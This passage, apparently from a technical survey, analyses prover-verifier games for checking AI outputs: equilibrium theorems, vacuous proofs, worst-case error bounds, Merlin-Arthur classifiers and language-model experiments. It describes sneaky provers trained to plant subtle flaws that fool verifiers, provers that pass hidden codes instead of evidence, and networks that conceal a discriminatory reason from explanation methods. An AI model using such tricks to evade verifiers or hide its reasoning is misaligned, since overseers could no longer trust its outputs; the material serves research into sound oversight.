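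The theorem also relies on the answer key, because both $R_V$ and $R_P$ contain $c$. If the key contains mistakes, the theorem still holds, but "correct" then means matching the key. For example, if the key listed the age of Shawna's father as 75 instead of 45, the helpful prover would have to argue for 75, a complete verifier would have to accept its solution, and a sound verifier would have to reject every solution that reaches 45. Kirchner and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem because they added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT to their data, and some of the answers may have been wrong. In a preliminary analysis, they found no significant difference in accuracy between verifiers trained on the synthetic problems and those trained on the original ones. For subjects with no answer key, they suggest that legibility learned elsewhere might carry over, but they trained on only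 one dataset and did not test this.

Steps 1 and 3 also fail if a prover does not find its best response, because each step assumes that the prover takes any available improvement. Imagine a sneaky prover that has only discovered false multiplications, such as 5 × 9 = 36. A verifier that checks only multiplication will reject all of this prover's solutions and have zero loss. It will still accept 75 as the father's age, because its training included no solution that misreads the question. A low verifier loss therefore depends on how thoroughly the sneaky prover searched as well as on how well the verifier checks. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and that their training aims for an approximate, local one.

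The remaining assumption is that a verifier with zero loss exists, which the proof of the converse presents as already known. One exists if the verifier can be any function, because it could then use $c$ itself as its score. Anil and colleagues stated the equivalent assumption explicitly by requiring the verifier's options to include at least one complete and sound rule. A small network's options may not include such a rule.

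To see what can happen then, suppose that for every right solution the helpful prover could write, there is a wrong solution that the verifier can't tell apart from it. The verifier has to give both the same score $m$. With logarithmic loss in bits, its average loss is

$$\tfrac12(-\log_2 m) + \tfrac12(-\log_2(1-m)),$$

which is lowest at $m = 0.5$, where it equals 1 bit. A verifier that reads nothing and always outputs 0.5 has the same loss. A verifier that checks arithmetic but not wording may be useful against ordinary mistakes, but at equilibrium it does no better than one that checks nothing, provided the sneaky prover can exploit the gap on every problem. A gap that starts as a failure of soundness thus ends in an uninformative verdict. The players are still in equilibrium, but steps 2 and 3 both fail because the verifier's loss isn't zero. Step 1 survives, because the alignment condition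 rewards the helpful prover for being right however poor the verifier is.

### Why a reward for convincingness alone is not enough

Suppose the reward is simply the verifier's score, $r(v,q) = v$, where $q$ indicates role alignment. A misaligned solution with a score of 0.9 then gets a higher reward than a role-aligned one with a score of 0.2, so the alignment condition fails. Kirchner and colleagues point this out but still try the reward as an alternative training scheme.

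Suppose the verifier gives every correct solution a score of 1 and every wrong solution a score of 0.99. If the provers care only about the score, both the helpful and the sneaky prover write correct solutions, and the verifier's loss is zero. This is an equilibrium, even though the verifier scores wrong solutions almost as highly as correct ones. Step 3 of the proof depends on the sneaky prover switching from a correct solution to a convincing wrong one. Here, switching would lower its score by 0.01, so it keeps writing correct solutions and the verifier is never penalized for its flaw.

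With the alignment condition in place, the sneaky prover has to write wrong solutions, and each one adds $-\log_2 0.01$, or 6.6 bits, to this verifier's loss. To reduce that loss, the verifier would have to lower its scores for wrong solutions. Because the sneaky prover is rewarded for errors, the verifier keeps receiving wrong solutions even when right ones would be more convincing.

Step 3 also depends on the convincingness condition. If every role-aligned solution earned the same reward, the sneaky prover could satisfy its role with an obviously wrong answer. It would earn no more for an error that the verifier might accept, so step 3 would fail when the prover's current solution was wrong.

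### Why the theorem permits vacuous proofs

Theorem 1 concerns whether the verifier accepts right answers, not why it accepts them. A verifier could solve each problem itself and compare its answer with the last line of the solution, ignoring everything else. It would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, so it would be complete and sound with any helpful prover that always answers correctly. By Theorem 1, it would be part of an equilibrium, even if the helpful prover wrote only the right answer or put paragraphs of irrelevant text before it.

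This conclusion follows directly from Kirchner and colleagues' definitions, though they don't draw it. They do say that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility, and they invite other definitions.

Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer also counts as correct. Suppose the helpful prover swaps the two multiples in the puzzle, making Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 3 × 15 = 45. Both steps misread the question, but the errors cancel. The table compares the verifier that solves the problem itself with one that also requires a full and valid derivation.

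| Solution | Counts as correct? | Score if the verifier solves the problem itself | Score if the verifier checks every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| "45", with no working | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 × 5 = 15, then 3 × 15 = 45 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 × 5 = 15, then 5 × 15 = 75 | No | 0 | 0 |

Both verifiers are complete and sound if the helpful prover writes the solution in the top row. Both therefore belong to equilibria with zero loss, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other. Training could even penalize the careful verifier, because if a helpful prover writes the solution with the swapped multiples, the game labels it correct, and a verifier that rejects it has a positive loss. The game never labels a solution wrong for bad reasoning alone, so a verifier gets no examples that teach it to reject such solutions.

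A bare answer can be a complete proof, since "89 and 97" proves that 8,633 is not prime. But the answer "45" is vacuous for the verifier in the table, because the verifier's confidence comes entirely from its own calculation. A person who can't do that calculation would gain nothing from the solution, even though the verifier's verdict is perfectly reliable.

One remedy is to limit what the verifier can do alone. Kirchner and colleagues describe their verifier as unable to produce a solution without a prover, even with unlimited data, but Theorem 1 does not include this limit. Hammond and Adam-Day include one in their definition of a prover-verifier game, which requires the verifier's lowest possible loss to be much higher when the prover sends random messages than when the prover is useful. This excludes a verifier that solves every problem itself, but it does not require the verifier to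 follow a chain of reasoning, since a short message may be enough to check an answer.

### Approximate equilibria

Theorem 1 covers only perfect play, but Hammond and Adam-Day allow for error in both the protocol and the equilibrium. As before, a protocol is valid if $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$, where $\epsilon_c$ is the worst error on "yes" instances with the intended prover and $\epsilon_s$ is the worst error on "no" instances with any prover.

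A protocol is valid exactly when its worst-case Youden's J is positive. This is the verifier's lowest recall on any "yes" instance, $1-\epsilon_c$, minus its highest false positive rate on any "no" instance, $\epsilon_s$. A verifier that accepts true claims 90% of the time and false claims up to 80% of the time therefore meets the requirement.

Repetition can make this verifier more reliable. If it runs the protocol 400 times on the same claim with fresh randomness and accepts only if more than 85% of the runs accept, both error rates fall below 1%. This works because the limits of 90% and 80% hold for every instance and every prover. Repetition would not help a deterministic verifier, because it would give the same verdict on the same proof each time.

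In an *approximate* equilibrium, each player's loss may exceed the lowest it could achieve by up to a set tolerance. Theorem 8 of Hammond and Adam-Day equates valid protocols with approximate verifier-leading equilibria. The prover's tolerance in this theorem is 1 minus the lowest sum of worst errors that any valid protocol achieves. If that sum is 0.2, the prover's loss may be up to 0.8 above that of its best response, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. The verifier's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest sum it can guarantee against provers that stay within their tolerance.

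Under these tolerances, a protocol stops being an approximate equilibrium at the same point it stops being valid, when its total error reaches 1. The theorem is therefore weaker than the word "approximate" suggests, and does not show that a training run close to an exact equilibrium produces a nearly perfect verifier. It also assumes that the players have at least one valid protocol available, so a verifier too weak to run one gets no guarantee here either.

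### Average errors and worst errors

A verifier with an average loss of exactly zero has zero loss on every problem that can occur, but one with a small average loss can still fail often on rare problems. A verifier's *worst-case loss* is its highest error probability on any problem. If a sneaky prover can always fool the verifier on one problem in 1,000 and never on the others, the average rate of accepted errors is 0.1%, but the worst-case loss is 100%.

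Machine-learning systems are usually trained to minimize average error, and Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this is enough for a worst-case guarantee if the game has two properties (Proposition 9). Under *worst-case uniform convergence*, the worst error in a large enough sample of problems is close to the worst error over all problems, whatever strategies the players use. Under *worst-case robustness*, the strategies that minimize average error on the sample also bring the worst error on that sample within some amount $\rho$ of the lowest achievable. Minimizing average error on the sample then gives, with high probability, a worst error over all problems that exceeds the lowest achievable by at most $\rho$ plus a small margin.

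The paper shows that both properties can hold under suitable conditions, but those conditions are hard to reconcile with word problems. Uniform convergence requires the verifier's error to change gradually between similar problems. A large sample then contains a problem similar to the worst one, with nearly the same error. But changing one word, from "five times as old" to "six times as old", makes a correct solution wrong.

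The condition for robustness is just as demanding. Let $W$ be the worst-case loss after training on the average, and let $\phi(\tau)$ be a guaranteed minimum share of problems on which the error is within $\tau$ of its worst value. Hammond and Adam-Day obtain

$$\rho = \min_{\tau}\;\big[(1-\phi(\tau))\,W + \phi(\tau)\,\tau\big].$$

If a verifier is always wrong on 1% of problems and always right on the rest, then $W = 1$, and $\phi(\tau)$ can be at most 0.01 for any $\tau$ up to 1, so $\rho$ is at least 0.99. The guarantee then allows almost any worst-case loss. It becomes useful when errors are spread evenly over problems, but a sneaky prover searches for a verifier's few weak points.

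The alternative is to search for hard problems directly. Hammond and Adam-Day add a third player, an adversary that picks one "yes" instance and one "no" instance to maximize the verifier's error. The approximate equilibria of this game match those of the original worst-case game if the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last (Proposition 10). This is a heavy requirement in practice, because the adversary must be able to produce any problem and the game relies on an answer key, so someone must know the correct answer to each problem it produces.

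### What a verifier has to know

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person deciding whether to accept one claim from an already trained model. The person questions the model and checks its replies. Zhang and colleagues call the knowledge and tools the person brings to the review an *information state*. It determines which questions are useful, since asking for a calculation doesn't help someone who can't check the result.

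For each check that counts as evidence, the verifier needs a known limit on how often a false claim would pass, whatever the model replies. It doesn't need to know the answer or see inside the model. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has a complete list of 100 requirements, such as "these two sessions, which share a speaker, do not overlap". If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails. A requirement drawn at random therefore exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/100, and a false claim passes with probability at most $f = 0.99$. The organiser can rely on this figure only because the list is complete and the original records are available for comparison.

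The verifier must also know how reliably it carries out its own checks. If it performs each one correctly with probability at least $g$, a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar f = 1-g(1-f).$$

The verifier multiplies a running measure of evidence by $1/\bar f$ after each passed check. It accepts when the measure reaches $1/\delta$ and rejects at the first failed check. Zhang and colleagues prove that this verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, even if the model adapts its replies to earlier questions.

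For the organiser, $g = 0.9$ gives $\bar f = 0.991$, and a 5% limit on false acceptance requires 332 passed checks. Requiring so many checks weakens the completeness guarantee, because each one is another chance to reject a true claim. A correct schedule is sure to pass only if the organiser makes no mistake in any of the 332 checks, and the guaranteed probability of this is $0.9^{332}$, less than one in a trillion.

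A stronger check makes the task manageable. Suppose the claim is that the matrices $A$ and $B$ multiply to give $C$. The verifier draws a random vector $t$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. If $C$ is wrong, the results differ with probability at least one half. If the model and the person are each about 99% reliable, five such checks accept a false claim with probability at most 3.3% and a true claim with probability at least 91%. Zhang and colleagues assumed these reliabilities for illustration and did not measure them in people.

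This framework gives a precise reason to disregard a vacuous proof. If a passage would pass just as often for a false claim as for a true one, then $f = 1$, and the evidence is multiplied by 1. The remarks about the meaning of "lemonade" therefore add no evidence, regardless of their length. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat requests for clarification as a guide to later questions but not as evidence.

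They would accept a language model as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim stayed below some limit whatever strategy the prover used. Theorem 1 would provide such a limit under its ideal assumptions, but training in the helpful-and-sneaky game provides only error rates against the attacks that researchers tried. Zhang and colleagues caution that an average success rate is not evidence for a limit that must hold in every situation.

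They also report simulations in which one model questions another without a prescribed list of checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Youden's J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, fell from 0.52 to −0.07, so acceptance no longer favoured right answers on the harder questions.

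Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims and so challenged only the parts it partly understood, but the results can't confirm this. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the same 513 questions, it accepted 73% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones, but that comparison changes the prover as well as the verifier.

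## Experiments with small networks: proofs that signal the answer without supporting it

The theorem for the helpful-and-sneaky game allows a verifier to accept right answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the proof. Small networks are useful for testing whether training produces such verifiers, because their proofs are simple enough that researchers can see whether they support the answer. When the prover and verifier only cooperate, the proofs often don't support it. Adding a sneaky prover largely solved this problem in the small tasks researchers tried, but the guarantee depends on how well the sneaky prover searches and on a property of the data that is generally impossible to measure.

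### A code that classifies perfectly

Suppose a verifier has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. A prover sees the whole picture and shows the verifier one piece of it. The two could learn a protocol in which the prover shows the boat or the island. But they could also learn a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". The verifier would then classify every picture correctly, although sea and sky are equally common in both classes.

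Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* to explain why high accuracy doesn't show that a proof is good. The prover's choice of a patch of sea signals its answer, but the patch is no evidence of a boat, so the proof is vacuous. If training rewards both networks only for accuracy, the code scores as well as the honest protocol, so training doesn't favour the honest one.

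### How a sneaky prover breaks the code

Wäldchen and colleagues add an adversary. They call the helpful prover Merlin, the sneaky prover Morgana and the verifier Arthur, after the Merlin-Arthur protocol, a type of interactive proof. Each prover selects a *feature*, a part of the input. The helpful prover tries to make the verifier name the correct class, and the sneaky prover tries to make it name the wrong one. The verifier sees only the feature, doesn't know which prover sent it, and may answer "Don't know!".

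The sneaky prover can exploit the sea-and-sky code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes the verifier answer "island". The verifier can avoid such errors by answering "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, but then the helpful prover can't use the code either. The helpful prover now does better by showing the boat itself. As in the erasure channel, the rules prevent the sneaky prover from forging this proof, because a prover can only show what is in the picture, and a picture of an island has no boat in it.

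Wäldchen and colleagues report two error rates, each for the worse of the two classes. The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is how often the verifier fails to name the correct class from the helpful prover's feature. The soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is how often the sneaky prover gets it to name the wrong class. "Don't know!" counts toward the completeness error but not the soundness error, so a verifier that always gives this answer is perfectly sound but useless.

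### What the error rates guarantee

Wäldchen and colleagues want to show that low error rates imply informative features. They define the *precision* of a feature as the share of all inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the input from which the prover took it. (This is a property of the feature, unlike the precision of a verifier's verdicts.) With equal numbers of boats and islands, a patch of sea has a precision of 0.5. The average over the features that the helpful prover $M$ selects satisfies

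$$\Pr(M) \;\ge\; 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s/B}.$$

Here $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The *relative success rate* $\alpha$ is the sneaky prover's success rate divided by the helpful prover's. The sneaky prover's rate is the share of wrong-class inputs on which it fools the verifier, counting only inputs that contain some feature the helpful prover uses successfully. The helpful prover's rate is measured on the corresponding inputs of the right class. The *asymmetric feature correlation* $\kappa$ measures how much more concentrated a set of features is in a few inputs in one class than in the other.

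The ratio $\kappa/\alpha$ matters a great deal. The table assumes balanced classes and error rates of 5%. The last column uses a second inequality from the same work to convert precision into information about the class, measured in bits, with one bit being enough to determine the class.

| $\kappa/\alpha$ | Guaranteed average precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
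| 10 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits |
| 100 | 0.11 | none |

A dataset of 14 pictures shows how a large $\kappa$ protects a code. The first class contains six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six different fruit. The second contains six pictures, each of one of those fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Every fish and every fruit therefore appears once in each class, so each has a precision of 0.5 and is no evidence of the class.

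The provers and verifier can still use fish to mean the first class and fruit to mean the second. This code works on 12 of the 14 pictures and fails on the two crowded ones. The sneaky prover can mislead the verifier with a fish only if a picture from the second class contains one, and there is only one such picture. Both error rates are 1/7 and $\kappa$ is 6, so the guaranteed precision is 0.36, which is below the true precision of 0.5. With 100 fish and 100 fruit, both error rates would fall below 1%, but the features would be just as uninformative.

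Another theorem avoids $\kappa$ by discarding the inputs on which the players fail. Without the two crowded pictures, each fish appears only in the first class and each fruit only in the second, so the features determine the class. But this guarantee covers only the inputs that remain, and it requires a sneaky prover that never misses a convincing feature. Exhaustive search can meet that requirement for a short data record, since 14 entries have only 3,432 subsets of seven, but not for a large image.

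There is no practical way to calculate $\kappa$ for most real datasets. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of features in a single input, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, that number doubles with every extra pixel. They instead assume that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are small constants, because they conjecture that a helpful prover would have trouble finding a set of features that exploits a large $\kappa$.

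The assumption about $\alpha$ can fail even if both provers are equally capable, because the sneaky prover may face a harder search. In another constructed dataset, each image in the first class has exactly $k$ non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed total. Each of these images has a partner in the second class that contains the same pixels among many others. The helpful prover shows the $k$ pixels for the first class and any $k+1$ non-zero pixels for the second. The verifier checks the total or the count and is always right. The $k$ pixels are not evidence for the first class, since the partner image contains them too. But to exploit this, the sneaky prover must find pixels in the partner image that add up to the total, which is the subset-sum problem, and no fast general method for solving it is known. The helpful prover doesn't need to search, because an image in the first class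 has no other non-zero pixels.

An adversary is also less useful if the verifier sees both provers' features together, as in a debate. In one example, each input is a pair of numbers. The first class contains (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and the second contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on. Except at the ends of the list, every number appears once in each class, so a single number is not evidence for either class. The helpful prover always shows the smaller number, and the verifier chooses the largest pair that fits everything it has seen. For (3, 4), the helpful prover shows the 3, which fits both (3, 4) and (3, 2), and the verifier correctly chooses (3, 4). If the sneaky prover adds the 4, only (3, 4) fits, so the verifier is still correct. The sneaky prover can make this code fail only if the verifier sees its number alone, in which case the 4 would lead the verifier to choose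 (5, 4), which is in the wrong class.

### Hiding a reason, and checking the bound

To test whether the adversary works in practice, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to discriminate by sex on census records and tried to make it hide this. The helpful prover could show one entry from each record and was penalized for showing "sex".

| Soundness required | Penalty for showing "sex" | What the helpful prover did | Result |
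|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | Showed "sex" | Discrimination succeeded |
| No | 3.5 | Showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women | Discrimination succeeded through a code |
| At least 90% | 3.5 | Showed "sex" despite the penalty | Discrimination succeeded, openly |
| At least 90% | 10 | Hid "sex" | Accuracy fell to 45% |

In the second row, the prover conveys its message through which entry it chooses, regardless of what the entry contains, as with the sea and the sky. A sneaky prover could break this code by swapping the two entries. Once the verifier had to resist such swaps, the helpful prover could either reveal the real reason or lose most of its accuracy.

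For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same task to deceive six common explanation methods, which score how much each entry contributed to a decision. The networks stayed about 98% accurate, but none of the methods strongly highlighted "sex".

The adversary doesn't stop the helpful prover from using a real substitute. The experiment in the table left out marital status and family relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When Wäldchen and colleagues put them back, the helpful prover hid "sex" and still reached 71%, mostly by showing the relationship. That entry is real evidence of a person's sex, not a code for it. For the same reason, the game can't remove a misleading pattern in the data. If every boat in a dataset is on water and nothing else is, water is a valid proof of "boat" there, even if it would work badly elsewhere. The census figures also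 come from the training epoch with the highest completeness among those that met the soundness target, so they show what the method can achieve, not what a typical epoch produces.

The same team tested its bound on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. These images are simple enough for the same feature to appear in several of them, so the team could measure the precision of features directly. One piece of a 4, for example, appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The measured precision was higher than the bound in every set-up, across 10 training runs, which supports the assumption about $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ for these digits. The bound was close for larger features but very loose for small ones, partly because the verifier tended to stop identifying one of the two classes. The same comparison would not be possible in a more complex dataset,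 where a feature large enough to indicate the class would rarely occur twice.

### From pixels to concepts

Selecting pixels becomes impractical for large images, and the selected pixels are often hard for people to interpret. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) address both problems by using concepts instead of pixels. A pretrained network, which stays fixed during training, first turns each image into a list of concepts. The helpful and sneaky provers then each select a few concepts, and the verifier names a class or abstains. Turan and colleagues report that their method outperforms pixel-based versions of the game on complex images and makes the verifier less reliant on misleading shortcuts in the training data.

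The theoretical guarantee extends to each class separately, with its own $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, and Turan and colleagues say that in general neither can be estimated from data. A smaller vocabulary gives the provers fewer ways to build a code, but this alone doesn't make the guarantee useful. Selecting 3 concepts from 20 still leaves 1,140 possible features per image, so the general limit on $\kappa$ would be 1,140, and the table above shows that even 100 is too large. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation and don't measure the bound in their experiments. They measure completeness and soundness against the sneaky prover they trained, so the strength of the evidence depends on how strong that prover is.

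### Freezing the verifier

Anil and colleagues dealt with this weakness in 2021 by attacking the verifier again after training. The first of their two tasks was the erasure channel from their theory, in which the verifier sees only the prover's message. In this experiment, the message was one of 16, and both players were small networks with one or two hidden layers.

The second task, FindThePlus, uses images of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels. Each image contains one 3 × 3 plus sign, and the verifier has to determine whether the plus is a particular colour. The verifier can examine only parts of the image, and the prover sends it a list of 32 numbers to guide where it looks. An honest prover sends the location of the plus. A cooperative prover could also use a code, such as pointing to a mostly red patch for "yes" and a mostly blue one for "no", regardless of where the plus is.

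On each task, Anil and colleagues trained one verifier with a prover that always argued for "yes" and another with a prover that always argued for the correct answer. They then froze both verifiers and ran two attacks on each. In one, they trained the prover further, for 500 steps on the erasure channel task. In the other, they adjusted the numbers in the prover's messages to raise the verifier's score.

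| Task | Training | Recall | Wrong claims rejected, trained prover | Wrong claims rejected, adjusted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Adversarial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Erasure channel | Cooperative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Adversarial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| FindThePlus | Cooperative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The original tables label the last two measures "precision", which can't be right because a recall of 1.0 means the verifier accepted some true claims, so its precision was above zero. The captions say "specificity", the share of wrong claims that the verifier rejects, which fits the numbers. The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity, so the attacks fooled the cooperatively trained verifiers every time and the adversarially trained ones at most 1% of the time.

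Accuracy during training would not have revealed this difference. A verifier that has learned a code with a cooperative prover can be right every time, because that prover never uses the code to lie. Even with an adversarial prover, the verifier may be relying on a pattern in the messages that reveals when the prover is lying. While both networks are training, the verifier can learn each new pattern as the prover drops the old one. Once the verifier is frozen, it can no longer adapt, and the attack then removes any such pattern it relied on.

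For FindThePlus, Anil and colleagues also plotted where the verifier looked. If the plus had the right colour, the prover sent the plus's location. Otherwise, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like a plus of that colour, and the verifier rejected the proof. Unlike error rates alone, these plots give direct evidence that the verifier had learned to check the location it received.

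On the erasure channel, training continued until the frozen verifier reached a perfect 1.0 on both measures, so the result shows that training can reach perfect scores but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so. Like the theory, the result also depends on the rule that the prover can't send message 1 on a "no" input. Without that rule, an attacker would send the message that the verifier accepts.

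Both tasks are also unusually easy to search thoroughly for false proofs. The erasure channel has 16 messages, and a 10 × 10 image has only 64 places for the plus, so a modest search would probably find a convincing false proof if one existed. Written solutions can take so many forms that a failed search is much weaker evidence that no convincing false proof exists. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier may accept false proofs that are hard to find. They chose tasks with a simple check that was known in advance, and leave problems without a known check to future work. The experiments show that adversarial training can lead a network to a sound check that is easy to learn, but not that it will do so when the check is hard to learn.

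### Getting the verifier to read the messages

Anil and colleagues used two tricks against the coordination problem, extra verifier updates and a pretrained prover, and their effects varied by task. On the erasure channel, five verifier updates for each prover update made training more stable, while pretraining the prover made no difference, probably because the task is so simple. On FindThePlus, the verifier got only one update for each prover update. Pretraining the prover for only 100 steps, to about 80% accuracy on the task, sped up learning considerably there.

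A pretrained prover's first messages contain traces of the correct answer, so the verifier probably begins by reading these signals and only later learns to check whether the proof supports the answer. To get the verifier to check, Anil and colleagues strengthened the prover during training. Once the verifier's accuracy on FindThePlus had stayed above 75% for 20 consecutive steps, they began increasing the number of prover updates per step, up to 15. The verifier needs help at first to find useful information in the messages, but later it needs a stronger opponent to expose what it has failed to check.

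### Graphs, where the verifier has to ask

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several forms of the game on graph isomorphism, a task where a single message is not enough. Two graphs, each a set of points joined by lines, are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one produces the other. The provers and verifiers were small networks, trained by reinforcement learning on 10,000 random graphs with about ten points each. The researchers chose the graphs to limit how well a verifier of a given depth could do without help.

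Experiments compared four games: the single-message game of Anil and colleagues, a debate between two opposing provers, a game in which the verifier exchanges several messages with one prover, and a version of that game with two provers who can't communicate with each other. In the multi-message game with one prover, the verifier learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. The other three games brought no improvement.

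Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task. A verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can keep answering correctly, the graphs are probably isomorphic. This method is impossible in the single-message game because the verifier can't ask anything, and it is harder to learn with two provers. The ranking is therefore not evidence that an exchange with one prover is better in general.

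They also varied the verifier's size and tested each verifier with both a useful prover and one that sent random messages. The useful prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to carry out the check. The smallest verifiers failed even with help. Comparing the two provers is a good test for vacuous proofs, because a verifier that ignores the messages would do equally well with both.

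### Checking programs with language models

The second experiment in *Neural Interactive Proofs* used language models, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program matched an English description. For each programming problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. They kept a bug only if the altered program was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The median bug changed seven characters.

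The models went through eight rounds of *expert iteration*, which fine-tunes them on conversations that ended well. Every form of the game improved on a verifier trained alone. The exchanges with one prover and with two separated provers gained the most, around 11% in accuracy.

Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline. Both the verifier trained alone and the debate verifier had drifted towards rejecting everything. Expert iteration makes this worse because it keeps only the conversations in which the verifier was right. Suppose a cautious verifier accepts 10 of 50 correct programs and rejects 45 of 50 faulty ones. Of its 55 right verdicts, 45 are rejections, so rejections make up 82% of the verdicts it trains on next, although half of the original programs were correct. Each round can push it further towards giving the same verdict regardless of the program.

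Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true answer in some of the conversations, in a proportion that changed over training. This greatly reduced the slide towards rejection, and the verifier trained alone became much more accurate. The other verifiers' accuracy changed little, with some improving and others getting worse. The advantage of having a prover must have shrunk, so the 11% is better read as an upper estimate of what the proofs contributed.

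The researchers also wanted a measure closer to the worst-case errors in their theory. They ran each test program through the game 10 times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most forms of the game did significantly better than the verifier trained alone, and the one with two separated provers did best. After the change to training, every form did better on this measure, especially debate.

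A verifier can do well on this measure by being inconsistent as well as by being accurate. One that tossed a coin would be wrong 10 times in a row on only about 0.1% of programs, while one that was right on 80% of programs and never changed its verdict on a given program would be wrong 10 times in a row on 20%. The results are therefore useful only alongside the accuracy figures. The measure also uses the provers from training, which makes it a milder test than the one Anil and colleagues applied to their tiny networks. A prover that continued to train against the frozen verifier might find programs on which it could fool the verifier every time.

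## Training language models in rounds: how the verifier learns to reject convincing wrong answers

The small-network experiments tested a trained verifier by freezing it and training a prover against it. Kirchner and colleagues make this attack part of training. In each round they train a verifier, freeze it, train a prover to produce solutions that it accepts, and add those solutions to the next verifier's training data. Over several rounds on grade-school maths, the sneaky prover took longer and longer to find wrong answers that the verifier would accept. The outcome depended heavily on how they rewarded the prover, and the reward that meets their theorem's conditions worked less well than one that violates them.

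### One round of training

The prover and the verifier both come from the GPT-4 family. The main results use a *relative size* of about 1/1000, meaning that the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Before the game, Kirchner and colleagues lightly fine-tuned both models on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations. They then split their word problems at random into two equal sets, one for training the prover and one for training the verifier. During prover training, the verifier therefore scores solutions to problems whose answers it could not have memorised in its own training.

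Each round has three steps.

1. **Collect solutions.** In round 0, the initial prover solves problems after seeing a few worked examples, and its ordinary mistakes supply the wrong solutions. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds replace some of these. Each prover contributes equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. **Train the verifier.** A fresh copy of the initial verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
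3. **Train the prover.** With the verifier frozen, a fresh copy of the initial prover learns by reinforcement learning to earn a reward that depends on the verifier's score and on the answer key.

One language model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover. For each problem, the prompt assigns it one of the two roles with equal probability. The sneaky prompt presents the task as a study aid and instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. It also includes a warning that a flaw that is too obvious will receive negative feedback. Training uses *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method that makes high-reward outputs more likely while limiting the size of each change. The prover also receives a small penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

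No weights carry over from one round to the next, so only the verifier's training data changes. The prover always starts from the same place, which makes the number of steps it needs to fool the verifier comparable between rounds. Each new verifier can learn about earlier tricks only from its training data. If that data came only from the latest prover, an old trick could work again, which is a good reason to keep solutions from every earlier round. But the number of solutions per problem stays fixed, so each earlier round's share shrinks as rounds accumulate.

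### Why a constant verdict gains nothing

In training, the verifier's score $V(x,z)$ can be any real number, not just one between 0 and 1. For a right solution $z_+$ and a wrong solution $z_-$ to the same problem $x$, the verifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(V(x,z_+)-V(x,z_-)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the first solution is the right one. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, but the text makes clear that right solutions should rank higher.) If the right solution scores one point more than the wrong one, the first term is 0.45 bits. If it scores one point less, the term is 1.89 bits.

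A verifier that gives every solution the same score has a difference of 0 for every pair and a loss of 1 bit. Even a slight ability to rank right solutions above wrong ones can bring the loss below that. In ordinary training, the verifier predicts the correctness of each solution separately. If 90% of solutions were right, a constant score of 0.9 would already have a loss of only 0.47 bits, so reading the solutions could lower the loss by much less.

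Balancing removes the reward for guessing the base rate, and the pairwise comparison removes the reward for guessing from the problem alone. A verifier might otherwise learn that provers usually get short problems right and long ones wrong, and predict correctness fairly well without looking at any solution. Both solutions in a pair answer the same problem, so a score based only on the problem cancels out. The comparisons would also be unchanged if the verifier added 100 to every score for one problem. The second term in the loss prevents such shifts by penalizing large scores.

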